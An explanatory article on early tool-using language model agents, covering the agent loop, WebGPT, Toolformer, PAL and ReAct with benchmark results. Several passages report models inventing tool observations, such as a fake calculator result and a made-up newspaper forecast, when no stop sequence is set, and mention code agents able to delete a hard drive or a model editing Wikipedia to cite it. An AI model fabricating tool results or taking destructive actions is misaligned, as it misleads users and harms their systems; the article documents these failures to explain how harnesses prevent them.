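# Early tool-using language model agents (2022 to 2023) and the ChatGPT plugins that followed

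## How a program that only writes text can use a tool

A tool-using language model agent combines a language model with ordinary software that runs other programs for it. The model only produces text. When that text contains a request in an agreed form, such as the name of a calculator and a sum, the software runs the calculator, adds the result to the text and has the model continue from there. Researchers and hobbyists wrote many programs of this kind in 2022 and early 2023. In March 2023 OpenAI added an official version, called plugins, to its chatbot ChatGPT. The plugins lasted about a year, but coding agents in 2026 still use the same cycle of request, result and continuation.

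### Continuing a text

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text. It handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or short groups of digits, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. A paragraph of output takes a hundred or more of these steps.

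This procedure is not designed to answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model trained only to predict text. Given the input "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced George W. Bush, but then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and the weekday on which 2009 began.

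The text that goes into the model is called the prompt, and its length is limited by the context window. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) defines the context window as the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, for one call to the model. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model from which ChatGPT descends, had a window of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words. A model can draw only on the prompt and on what training left in its weights (the numbers inside it). It keeps nothing from one call to the next, so a chat program creates the impression of memory by sending the earlier conversation with each new message.

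The two ways to get a particular behaviour from such a program are prompting and fine-tuning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) set out the vocabulary for both. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, while a few-shot prompt also includes worked examples, typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 experiments because that was how many fit in the context window. Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the examples have an effect only while they are in the prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on examples of the desired behaviour, usually thousands or more.

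Either prompting or fine-tuning can get a model to use tools. *Toolformer* (2023) fine-tuned a model on text with calculator and search requests inserted into it. For a hobbyist in 2022, prompting took much less work, since adding a tool required only a few more lines of English.

### Three gaps

*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts the uses of tools into computation, perception and action, three things that a language model does badly or cannot do on its own.

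Larger models have narrowed the gap in exact calculation without closing it, even though this is the gap that scale seems most likely to close. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues gave several models 100 addition problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. The accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all models from 2025, dropped well below 100% as the numbers grew. In most of the mistakes, the model had either shifted one number by a few places or mishandled a carry in a borderline column, where the digits add up to exactly 9 or 10. The carry mistakes behaved as if they were independent. If a model mishandles each borderline carry with probability *p*, it gets a sum with *n* of them right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a 2% error rate over ten such carries leaves an 82% chance of a correct answer. Multiplication is harder. In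 *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the strongest models stayed above 50% accuracy up to eight-digit numbers, and every model failed at fifteen digits.

A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run Python did far better on the addition test. Its remaining errors came when it did not use Python or copied Python's answer wrongly.

A calculator corrects only errors in arithmetic. *Augmented Language Models* (Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, 2023) collects results on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Putting worked solutions into the prompt raised the score of one GPT-3 model, text-davinci-002, from 15.6% to 46.9%. Adding a calculator as well gained nothing for this model, 2.3 points for a related model trained on code, and 4 points for Google's PaLM. Most of the remaining errors presumably came from setting up the wrong sum, which a calculator can't fix.

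The gap in information is different because no improvement in the model can close it. The weights hold nothing that happened after training ended, and nothing else that was missing from the training data, such as a company's sales records or a user's calendar. In May 2023 a developer at the software consultancy Scott Logic (2023) asked GPT-3.5 for the previous day's high temperature in San Francisco. The model gave the date of "yesterday" as August 28, 2019, and answered 76°F, which was correct for that date.

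The second gap is action, since a model can write an email but cannot send it. Lambert gives the example of a request to move all the research papers in a downloads folder to another directory and put their dates in the file names, a task that the weights alone "cannot even attempt". Mialon and colleagues point out that a model outputs Python code for a sum and Python code for moving a robotic arm in the same way, as text. A mechanism that closes the first gap therefore closes this one too, without any extra components. Mistaken actions can be harder to undo than mistaken calculations, though, because a program cannot recall a message that someone has already read.

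The list has hardly changed since. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), a paper on how models learn a tool's behaviour by trying it out, opens its background section with three limits of language models: their knowledge is fixed, they cannot act in the real world and they are unreliable at addition. But Wang and colleagues found that tools help little with translation or summarization, where the available tool would usually be another neural network, often weaker than the model calling it.

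### The agent loop

A tool is a program outside the language model that software can run at the model's request, such as a calculator, a search engine or a Python console. A tool call is a piece of model output that names a tool and gives its input in a form other software can read. The text the tool returns is called the observation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the code around the model the harness, and most of the steps described below happen there.

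The whole cycle, the agent loop, fits in ten lines of pseudocode:

```
text = instructions + tool descriptions + question
repeat at most 10 times:
    output = model(text, stop at "Observation:")
    text = text + output
    if output contains "Final answer:":
        return what follows "Final answer:"
    name, input = find_tool_call(output)
    result = run(tools[name], input)
    text = text + "Observation: " + result
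return "no answer within the step limit"
```

The instructions in the first line tell the model which tools exist and give the format for using them, which is "Tool:" and a name, "Input:" and the input, then "Observation:" and the result. They also tell it to mark the end with "Final answer:". The model starts writing in the third line, and generation halts when it produces the stop sequence, "Observation:". The harness searches the output for the labels, runs the tool the model named, and adds the result where the model stopped. Then it calls the model again on all the text so far.

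A developer at Scott Logic built such a loop in about 80 lines of JavaScript to learn how the popular library LangChain worked. When asked for the square root of 25, the model requested the calculator with the input `25^(1/2)`. The harness added the result, 5, to the prompt and called the model again, and the model wrote the answer as a sentence. A question about San Francisco's temperature in both Fahrenheit and Celsius took three calls to the model. The model first requested a search, which returned 54°F, and then requested the calculator with `(54-32)*5/9`. The developer had not programmed the order of these steps or the conversion formula. The model could use the number 54 in its second request only because the harness had added the search result to the prompt.

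Scott Logic's version had no step limit, so a model that kept requesting tools would have kept the loop running, and the bill rising, until somebody stopped it.

The context window is a second limit, because the text grows with every round. Suppose the first prompt takes 500 tokens and each round adds 150. After ten rounds the text is 2,000 tokens long and nearly fills GPT-3's window. The harness has by then sent 11,750 tokens in total, because every call repeats all the earlier rounds, and that total rises with the square of the number of rounds. Bolin describes the same growth in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which may make hundreds of tool calls for one request. When the text passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter stand-in and continues.

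### What happens without the stop sequence

Take the product 4,817 × 6,295, and suppose that the harness leaves out the stop sequence. The model writes its tool call. The instructions have shown that an observation follows a tool call, so the most likely continuation is the word "Observation:", and after that a plausible number. The model's output could look like this:

```
Tool: calculator
Input: 4817 * 6295
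Observation: 30313015
Final answer: 30313015
```

The model wrote all four lines, and no calculator ran. The third line has the right length and the right last digit, but it is wrong (the product is 30,323,015). A user who sees the log cannot tell it from a real one. With the stop sequence in place, generation stops after the second line, and the harness runs the calculator and inserts the correct number into the text before the model continues.

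This numerical example is invented, but the failure is easy to reproduce. When Scott Logic's developer first ran the San Francisco question without a stop sequence, GPT-3.5 made up a search result, including a *San Francisco Chronicle* article that forecast 69 degrees. Hugging Face's *Dummy Agent Library*, a lesson in an online course on agents, shows the same failure with Llama 4 Scout, a 2025 model. Asked about the weather in London, the model wrote a tool call and then its own observation that it was partly cloudy and 12°C. Setting "Observation:" as the stop sequence fixed the problem in both cases.

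A stop sequence ensures that the observation comes from the tool, but it doesn't ensure that the tool is right or that the model requests it at all. Hugging Face's weather tool was a dummy that returned "sunny with low temperatures" for any city, and the model reported that London was sunny. Scott Logic's developer found that GPT-3.5 sometimes skipped the calculator and did the sum itself.

### Tools on the web

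A calculator can run on the same computer as the harness. Search engines, shops and airlines run their services on other computers, which programs reach through a web API (application programming interface), a set of web addresses where a service accepts requests from other programs. The calling program sends a request to one of these addresses in the format the service requires, often with a secret key that identifies the customer. The service replies with data instead of a page laid out for people to read. The data is usually in JSON, a plain-text format made up of named fields and their values.

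Scott Logic's search tool is just one function. It puts the model's search terms into an address at SerpApi, a service that runs Google searches and returns the results as JSON. The function takes only the short direct answer that Google displays above some results and passes it to the model as the observation. If Google displayed no direct answer, the model receives the word "undefined" instead.

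Request and reply are both text, which is why web APIs suit language models so well. To connect one more service, a developer writes a short function and a description for the prompt. The main steps from there to the present came in this order:

- December 2021: WebGPT
- October 2022: ReAct and LangChain
- November 2022: PAL
- February 2023: Toolformer
- March 2023: ChatGPT plugins and Auto-GPT
- June 2023: function calling in OpenAI's API
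- April 2024: the end of ChatGPT plugins
- November 2024: the Model Context Protocol
- January 2026: OpenAI's published account of the Codex agent loop

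## From trained tool users to a Python console in the prompt, 2021 to early 2023

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI's December 2021 paper on a browsing model, assumed that a language model needs training before it can use a tool. The paper argued that a model trained on ordinary text could not operate OpenAI's text-only web browser because it would not know the format of valid commands, so OpenAI hired people to demonstrate the browser thousands of times. Nine months later Riley Goodside, who posted experiments with GPT-3 on Twitter, explained a format to GPT-3 in a few sentences of English, and the model followed it.

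### Tool use from demonstrations

WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that answers questions by browsing. The model can search Bing, click a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, quote a passage or end the session, and the software ignores any other output. Before each command, the model receives a new summary with the question, the text at its current place on the page and a few other details. Unlike in the agent loop described above, the prompt doesn't grow with every step, but the model has no record of earlier pages beyond what the summary holds. When the model quotes a passage, the software saves it with the page's title and domain name. Browsing ends after at most 100 actions, and the model then writes its answer from the question and the saved quotations.

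About 6,000 demonstrations, mostly for questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", showed which command a person would issue at each point. Nakano and colleagues also collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which people chose the better of two answers, and used most of them to train a second model to predict such choices. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest predicted rating. Human judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time. Much of this advantage came from the selection step, since judges preferred the 64-answer system to one trained on demonstrations alone 68% of the time.

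WebGPT could quote real pages and still give a false answer. It answered a trick question about whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success by saying that the power of thought can make a wish come true. The browser had worked correctly, but the model had relied on a bad page.

Google's LaMDA, a family of dialogue models with up to 137 billion parameters, uses tools to check its draft replies. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a conversation about the tennis player Rafael Nadal, in which the model drafts "He is 31 years old right now". The model then writes a line that begins with "TS", for toolset, followed by a query about Nadal's age. The software sends the query to a calculator, a translator and a search system and joins whatever they return, so the model never has to pick a tool. The calculator returns nothing for text that it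 cannot parse. The search system returns 35. The model then writes a line with the corrected age, beginning with "User" so that the software sends it to the person. It could instead have started the line with "TS" to run another search. Google capped the number of such queries, at four in one published example, to prevent an endless loop.

Crowdworkers created the training data for this routine, 40,000 annotated turns of dialogue, by looking up the model's claims with the same tools and rewriting its statements. After training, known sources supported 73.2% of the responses that made claims about the outside world. Crowdworkers with access to the tools still scored much higher.

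### MRKL systems: a router and its experts

WebGPT and LaMDA each had a fixed set of tools, and adding one would presumably have required new demonstrations and another round of fine-tuning. In May 2022, *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022), from AI21 Labs, proposed leaving the large model unchanged and arranging the tools around it. MRKL, pronounced "miracle", stands for Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language.

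A MRKL system consists of a router and a set of modules, which Karpas and colleagues call experts. An expert can be another language model or a conventional program, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a connection to a company's database. The router is a specialized neural network that reads each input and sends it to the expert that fits best. The expert's output goes to the user or to another expert, so the system can answer questions with several parts. If no expert fits, the router sends the input to the large general-purpose model, and the user gets the answer that model would have given on its own.

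The purpose of this division was to reduce retraining. Fine-tuning a large model on one task makes it less versatile, and a model already trained on many tasks tends to lose old skills when it learns a new one, so adding a task means retraining on the entire collection. In a MRKL system, engineers train each new expert separately and retrain only the router, which takes comparatively little computation. Users can also see where an answer came from if the system reports that it used the calculator.

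The difficult part is passing the right input to a conventional program. A calculator needs numbers and an operation, but a user may write "I dropped one ball" and mean a subtraction. Karpas and colleagues deferred the question of how the router chooses an expert, and tested only whether Jurassic-X, AI21's MRKL system, could extract the numbers and the operation from a sentence.

They used a model with 7 billion parameters and prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only a few artificial tokens (ten in this case) placed before the input. The training set for the first experiment contained 40 additions of one-digit numbers, all in the form "How much is 5 plus 3?" The system then got every test addition right, with numbers of up to nine digits. The result was the same for multiplication, except at six digits, where the system made one mistake in 50 problems. GPT-3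 without a calculator fell from 100% on two-digit additions to 80.4% at three digits, 25.5% at four and 9.3% at five.

These figures compare different tasks. GPT-3 had to add the numbers, while Jurassic-X only had to copy them into a tool call, and copying nine digits isn't much harder than copying one. Training wasn't necessary for sums written in digits. In an appendix, Karpas and colleagues report that an ordinary few-shot prompt with ten examples also reached 100% at every length.

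Changes of wording caused much more trouble. When trained on digits, the system answered only 15.6% of questions correctly if the test spelled out the numbers, as in "twenty seven plus thirteen". When trained on words and tested on digits, it scored 98.7%. Training on addition carried over well to subtraction (96%) and multiplication (97%), but badly to division (47.7%). In the last experiment, the system was trained on problems with one operation and tested on problems with two. It scored above 90% on 11 of the 16 combinations, but 1% on questions of the form "What is the sum of A and the product of B and C?" All the test sentences came from a small set of templates, so real questions would probably have been harder.

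### Toolformer: keeping the calls that help

Demonstrations and templates both take human work for every tool. *Toolformer*, which Meta published in February 2023, replaced most of that work with an automatic test of whether a tool call is useful. *Toolformer* is based on GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, about one twenty-fifth the size of GPT-3. Its five tools are a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering model.

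The procedure starts with ordinary web text. A few-shot prompt with a handful of examples gets GPT-J to propose tool calls, and the software considers only positions where the model gives a fairly high probability to the start of a call. The software then runs every proposed call and measures how well the model predicts the words after that position, with and without the result. The measure is a loss, which is lower when the prediction is better:

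```
L(z) = − Σ w(t) · log p( x(i+t) | z, all text before x(i+t) )
```

Here *i* is the position of the call, *x(i+t)* is the token *t* places further on, and *z* is extra text at the start of the passage. (The extra text goes at the start because GPT-J has not yet seen tool calls in the middle of sentences, where they would make its predictions worse.) The weights *w(t)* are 1/3, 4/15, 1/5, 2/15 and 1/15 for the first five tokens and zero after that, so a result counts only if it helps immediately. The software computes the loss with no extra text, with the call alone, and with the call and its result. It keeps the call if

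```
min( L(nothing), L(call) ) − L(call and result) ≥ threshold
```

The comparison with the call alone is necessary because a question's wording can reveal the next words, even if the tool contributes nothing.

One of the web texts gives the length of the Nile as 6,853 kilometers. A call to the question-answering model just before that number returned "6,853 km" and scored 2.08, meaning the weighted geometric mean probability of the following tokens rose about eightfold (*e* to the power of 2.08 is 8.0). In a medical text with the words "85 patients (23%)", the model proposed dividing 85 by 23. That call scored −0.02, so the filter removed it. The filter makes mistakes, however. A Wikipedia search for "Fast train success", inserted into a promotional text, returned a passage about a hit song from 1971 and still scored 0.92.

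The last step is to fine-tune GPT-J on the web text with the surviving calls in place. When the finished model writes a call, it ends the input with an arrow, which works as a stop sequence. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of the tests, none of which included worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | Tool used most | GPT-J | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv (math word problems) | calculator | 7.5 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
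| SVAMP (math word problems) | calculator | 5.2 | 29.4 | 10.0 |
| T-REx (missing facts) | question answering | 31.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | Wikipedia search | 43.9 | 48.8 | 65.9 |
| Dateset (questions about dates) | calendar | 3.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |

On math, Toolformer, a small model with a calculator, did far better than a model 25 times its size. Part of the gain came from fine-tuning, because Toolformer scored 14.8% on ASDiv with its tools switched off. The search tool helped much less. It often returned poor matches, and the software allowed only one call per question, so Toolformer could not rephrase a query and try again. To make Toolformer use tools more often, the software in these tests started a call whenever the marker for one was among the ten most likely next tokens. When the software followed the usual rule of taking the single most likely token, Toolformer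 used a tool on only 8.5% of the questions in one set.

The limit was meant to keep the model from calling tools over and over without answering, but lifting it would not have taught Toolformer to combine tools. The procedure samples calls for each tool separately, so the training text never shows the output of one tool going into another. Toolformer could not look up today's date and then use it to find out who plays for a football club on that date. The method was also inefficient for some tools, because more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls. It suits only tools that look things up or calculate, since the software has to run every proposed call, and a call counts as useful only if its result helps the model predict existing text. The method would not work for sending email, because the software would send every proposed message and sending it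 would not improve the prediction.

### "You are GPT-3, and you can't do math"

By the time *Toolformer* appeared, people had been getting GPT-3 to call tools for months without training it to do so. On September 10, 2022, Riley Goodside, posting as goodside (2022), showed screenshots of GPT-3 answering math questions using a Python console. The prompt began, "You are GPT-3, and you can't do math."

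The LangChain library later reused this prompt, and its copy on Hugging Face has the full text. According to the prompt, the model can do basic math and has an impressive memory, but can't do calculations that a human could not do in their head. The prompt also describes the model's "annoying tendency" to make up specific but wrong answers, and its new connection to Python. The format for hard calculations consists of the question, a block of code that prints the required number, a block for the code's output, and the answer. Other questions need only the question and the answer, so the model has to choose between using Python and answering directly. LangChain's copy ends with one worked example, the product 37,593 × 67.

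GPT-3 was not connected to Python, so Goodside did the harness's job by hand, copying GPT-3's code into a console, running it, and pasting the output back into the prompt. GPT-3 then continued with the answer. When another user asked what was doing the math, Goodside described this routine and added that GPT-3 could try to predict the output itself but would get it wrong. The aim was for the model to "recognize what it cannot do and use tools, as we do". The same approach worked with Google results, in a prompt that asked GPT-3 to find out whether the singer Harry Styles was single. Goodside also suggested a version for Wikipedia in which a second copy of GPT-3 would read the article and pass the answer back to the first.

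Another user remembered seeing something similar with JavaScript a few months earlier on the boards of Eleuther, an open AI research group. Goodside agreed, and said the only potentially new part was doing it with instructions and no fine-tuning.

Two days after Goodside's post, the AI researcher Sergey Karayev published a version without the copying and pasting. According to The Decoder's *AI researchers push GPT-3's boundaries with Python*, Karayev's prompt made GPT-3 answer questions with a Python statement or a short program, which a cloud interpreter then ran for the user. Karayev thanked Goodside and Amjad Masad of the coding site Replit for the idea and the program. (According to LangChain's *llm_math*, LangChain's first math module is "heavily borrowed" from Masad's code.) The program could do exact arithmetic and fetch current stock prices, and another user had it draw a sphere.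 Python gave the model many tools at once, because the model could use any web API that a short program could call. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, often a critic of language models, called the experiment a "nice step" towards combining neural networks with symbolic systems.

This generality also made the prompt dangerous. Goodside warned that it "will gladly delete your hard drive if asked" and told readers not to use it outside a security sandbox, an isolated environment from which code cannot reach the rest of the computer. Karayev also strongly advised against running his program on a local machine. It automated the tedious manual steps in Goodside's version, which removed the user's chance to check each piece of code before it ran.

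By October 17 Goodside had published a longer prompt, which the software developer Simon Willison described in a blog post, *You are GPT-3* (2022). The new prompt added Wikipedia lookup and string operations such as reversing a word, which are hard for a model that handles tokens instead of letters. It also replaced the plain Python console with IPython, an interactive console that labels the first input "In [1]:" and its result "Out[1]:". Goodside still pasted the code and the results by hand, but used "Out[" as the stop sequence, because a model imitating an IPython session would start to invent a result at that label.

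Instructions were enough for Goodside, although Nakano and colleagues had thought that only training would do. The model was probably better by then. In January 2022 OpenAI had released its InstructGPT models, which, as The Decoder notes, follow instructions better than the original GPT-3. The choice of tool must have helped too. The web is full of Python code and console sessions, so GPT-3's training data included plenty of examples, whereas the commands for WebGPT's browser existed nowhere outside OpenAI.

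### How much Python helps

Screenshots show that a method can work, but they don't show how often. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, provided the measurements in November 2022. PAL stands for program-aided language models. The usual way to improve a model's math at the time was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples in the prompt include worked solutions in prose. Gao and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, replaced the prose with short programs. One of their examples is this problem: Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels for $3 each, so how much money does she have left? The solution in the prompt is a short program along these lines:

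```
budget = 23
bagels = 5
price_each = 3
total_price = bagels * price_each
answer = budget - total_price
```

The number 8 does not appear in it. The prompt contains a few such examples followed by a new question, and the model writes a program in the same style. Python runs the program, and the value of `answer` is the result.

On GSM8K, the set of school word problems mentioned earlier, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 19.7% when it had to answer directly, 65.6% with prose solutions and 72.0% with programs. Google's PaLM, a much larger model with 540 billion parameters, reached 56.9% with prose. Programs raised code-davinci-002's score 6.4 points above prose, well over the 2.3 points that a calculator added. This is probably because a program, besides doing the arithmetic, stores every intermediate value under a name that later lines use, so the model has fewer chances to carry the wrong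 number forward.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the prompt format alone could explain the gain by having the model write the program and then predict the answer without running it. Accuracy fell to 23.2%, only 3.5 points above direct answers. The names in the program also matter, although they don't change what Python computes. On two other tasks, replacing the descriptive names with random characters and deleting the comments made the results worse than those of prose solutions.

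GSM8K understates the benefit, because half the numbers in it are whole numbers from 0 to 8. Gao and colleagues therefore made a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits. Accuracy dropped from 65.6% to 23.1% with prose solutions, and from 72.0% to 61.2% with programs. (These figures are from the paper's table; its text gives 20.1% and 61.5% for GSM-Hard.) To find out why prose did so badly, they compared 25 pairs of solutions, with and without the large number. In 16 pairs the reasoning was nearly identical, so the model had mostly understood the problem and failed at the arithmetic. Python does the arithmetic correctly, so the remaining drop of about 11 points presumably came from errors in the programs, perhaps because problems with unrealistically large quantities are less familiar to the model.

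Programs also helped with counting and with keeping track of objects. In one example in the prompt, the question is how many vegetables there are in a list of furniture and groceries. The program puts the vegetables and their quantities in a table, with a comment that the chair, the tables and the fridges don't count, and Python adds up the quantities. Accuracy on the counting task rose from 73.0% with prose to 96.7% with programs. For a new question, the model still had to decide which items to count, and a mistake there would have made the total wrong.

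The advantage of programs over prose was smaller when the model wrote 40 solutions to each GSM8K problem and the most common answer won. Programs then scored 80.4% and prose 78.0%. Arithmetic slips tend to give a different wrong answer each time, so voting removes many of them, but it costs 40 times as much. Shortly after Gao and colleagues, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, reported that a similar method gave an average gain of around 12% over prose solutions on eight sets of math and finance questions.

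PAL runs Python once, at the end, and never returns the result to the model, so it is not an agent loop. Gao and colleagues pointed out that one could run the program in pieces and return each result to the model, as OpenAI's code interpreter for ChatGPT later did. They used a single run to keep the experiments simple.

### Training or prompting

Training takes a lot of data or computation up front. WebGPT needed thousands of demonstrations and LaMDA tens of thousands of annotated turns, and although *Toolformer* needed only a few examples per tool, it had to process a great deal of text to find enough useful calls. A prompt takes an afternoon to write, but Mialon and colleagues list its drawbacks: somebody has to find wording that works, the model has to process a long prompt again for every question, and the context window limits the number of examples. These drawbacks hardly mattered for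 a hobbyist with a few hundred questions, but they could for a company with millions of users.

A prompt was also far easier to change than a trained model. Goodside went from arithmetic to Google results to Wikipedia within weeks by writing more instructions in English, while WebGPT was limited to its browser commands.

In the early evidence, training was more reliable than few-shot prompting. The closest thing to a direct comparison is the appendix by Karpas and colleagues, which tests both methods on the same problems. When the numbers were written as words, the few-shot prompt was right 62% of the time at four digits, 17% at seven and never at nine. The system trained on number words was right at least 95% of the time at all these lengths. Rephrasing the question as an unfinished sentence, "The sum of 5 and 3 is", cut the few-shot prompt's accuracy to 22% and the trained system's only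 to 99.3%. But training was reliable only for the kind of input it had covered, as the 15.6% accuracy on unfamiliar number words showed. Whether Toolformer used a tool often depended on the exact wording of the question.

The comparison also used a 7-billion-parameter model from 2021, and prompting benefited more than training from the next few models. Gao and colleagues tried their method on three successive versions of OpenAI's text-davinci. Programs did worse than prose solutions with the first version but better with the second and third. Anyone with a working prompt could get the improvement by switching to the newer model, whereas replacing a fine-tuned model meant paying to train another.

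WebGPT's narrow set of commands made it safer. Nakano and colleagues considered whether a model with access to web forms might edit Wikipedia in order to cite it. They judged the risk from WebGPT very low, largely because it could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links. A Python console has no such restriction, so Karayev's program could do whatever its code and environment permitted, and all the protection had to come from the sandbox.

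Later systems combined the two methods. Model makers now train general-purpose models to produce tool calls, and developers describe the particular tools in the prompt. LangChain's documentation marks its old math component, `LLMMathChain`, as deprecated and recommends a replacement that uses the model's built-in tool calling.

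## ReAct: alternating reasoning and action

A PAL program is complete before Python runs it, so the model can't change its plan after seeing a result. ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"), a prompting method from October 2022, has the model write a short piece of reasoning between each result and the next tool call. Researchers had mostly studied chain-of-thought prompts for reasoning separately from prompts that get a model to issue commands, and *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined the two. Yao and colleagues, who worked at Princeton and Google, tested the method mainly on the 540-billion-parameter PaLM without changing its weights. LangChain later supplied a template for it.

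### A thought as an action

In the paper's formal description, an agent receives observations and takes actions. Its context at step *t* is everything that has happened so far:

```
c_t = (o_1, a_1, ..., o_(t-1), a_(t-1), o_t)
```

Here *o* stands for an observation and *a* for an action. The agent chooses its next action with a policy, π(a_t | c_t), which gives the probability of each possible action in that context. For a tool-using agent, the policy is the language model and the context is the text in the prompt. The possible actions form a set A, such as the commands that a search tool accepts. ReAct enlarges this set:

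```
Â = A ∪ L
```

L is the set of everything one can write in ordinary language, and an action from L is called a thought. An ordinary action affects or queries something outside the model and brings back an observation. A thought brings back nothing and changes only the context:

```
c_(t+1) = (c_t, thought)
```

Writing a thought before an action can help because the model may need several inferences to get from the context to the right action. The thought puts the intermediate conclusions into the text, where they influence every later prediction. The agent loop needs no new parts, because a thought is text before the tool call, and the harness keeps it in the prompt without running anything.

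The language space L is unlimited, so learning from scratch which thoughts are useful would be very hard for an agent. Yao and colleagues therefore used a model that could already write plausible English, and showed it a few complete runs written by hand.

### One question, step by step

For questions about facts, the model had three actions. `search[entity]` returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with that name, or five similar names if there is no such page. `lookup[string]` returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, like Ctrl+F in a browser. `finish[answer]` ends the run. Much better search systems existed, but Yao and colleagues wanted the model to work out in words what to look for, as a person using Wikipedia would.

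The prompt for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from two or more Wikipedia passages, contained six worked examples. One of them goes as follows, in shortened and slightly reworded form:

```
Question:      Allie Goertz wrote a song about Milhouse from The Simpsons.
               Who did Matt Groening name Milhouse after?
Thought 1:     I only need to search Milhouse and find the namesake.
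Action 1:      Search[Milhouse]
Observation 1: Milhouse is a recurring character, created by Matt Groening.
Thought 2:     That doesn't give the namesake. I can look up "named after".
Action 2:      Lookup[named after]
Observation 2: (Result 1 / 1) The namesake is President Richard Nixon,
               whose middle name was Milhous.
Thought 3:     So the answer is Richard Nixon.
Action 3:      Finish[Richard Nixon]
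```

In the first thought, the model discards the song and the singer, which are irrelevant to the answer. In the second, it identifies what is missing from the observation and chooses a different tool to find it.

Another example is a question about the elevation of the area into which the eastern part of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends. According to the page on the orogeny, this area is the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" returns only a note that the name refers to two regions, so the next thought is to search for "High Plains (United States)" instead. A plan written before the first search could not have named that page.

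Ofir Press and colleagues published Self-Ask, another prompt for such questions, in the same month. The model writes follow-up questions and answers them one at a time before giving the final answer, and a search engine can supply the intermediate answers. They also measured the problem both prompts address, which they called the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines it as the proportion of cases in which a model gets each of two steps right separately but gets the combined question wrong. Press's group found the gap in the GPT-3 family, and the 2025 paper also found it in newer models. In Self-Ask, the follow-up question is both the reasoning and the search query. ReAct separates the two, which makes it easier to add tools that don't answer questions.

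### Questions and claims

Yao and colleagues made the comparison prompts by deleting parts of the ReAct examples. They removed the actions and observations to make a reasoning-only prompt, and the thoughts to make an action-only prompt, which loosely resembles WebGPT's browsing. In the second test, FEVER, the model has to judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or has too little information to decide. The table gives PaLM's percentage of correct answers alongside those of the best supervised systems.

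| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Reasoning only, most common of 21 answers | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Best combination of ReAct and reasoning only | 35.1 | 64.6 |
| Best supervised system | 67.5 | 89.5 |

ReAct did no better on HotpotQA than pure reasoning or a prompt that asked for the answer directly, although it was the only one of the three with access to Wikipedia. It scored about two points higher on both tests than a version that acted without writing out thoughts.

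FEVER suited ReAct better, because a false claim may differ from a true one in a single detail. One claim was that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. With reasoning alone, PaLM wrote that the film was made in 2010 and accepted the claim. With actions alone, it searched for the film and still accepted the claim. With ReAct, it searched for the film, wrote that it was made in 2007, and rejected the claim.

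The best results came from using one method as a fallback for the other. On HotpotQA, the software took the most common of the 21 reasoning-only answers if ReAct had not finished within seven steps. On FEVER, it began with reasoning alone and switched to ReAct when no answer made up at least half of the 21. These combinations scored higher than voting among the reasoning-only answers, by 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 4.2 on FEVER. The supervised systems were still far ahead, but according to Yao and Cao's blog post, also titled *ReAct* (2022), they were trained on about 140,000 HotpotQA examples and 90,000 FEVER examples. The ReAct prompts contained six examples for HotpotQA and three for FEVER.

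### How the runs failed

To find out why ReAct fell short on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues read 100 runs from ReAct and 100 from reasoning alone, half of each with correct answers and half with wrong ones. They labelled the wrong runs as follows.

| Cause of the wrong answer | ReAct | Reasoning only |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | not applicable |
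| Made-up facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Right answer in different words from the official one | 29% | 28% |

With 50 runs per column, these percentages are uncertain by up to about 14 points, but the difference in made-up facts is much too large to be chance. Access to Wikipedia had removed the main cause of wrong answers, but ReAct had far more reasoning errors. These included a failure specific to ReAct, in which the model gets stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues suspected that the cause was greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most likely next token. Allowing more than seven steps would hardly have helped, since fewer than 1% of the correct HotpotQA runs used all seven. Auto-GPT's users would run into similar loops in 2023.

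The model also had trouble recovering from empty or irrelevant search results. The search tool matched exact page names, so a slightly wrong name could make a search fail. For example, a search for "goddess frigg" found no page because the page is called "Frigg".

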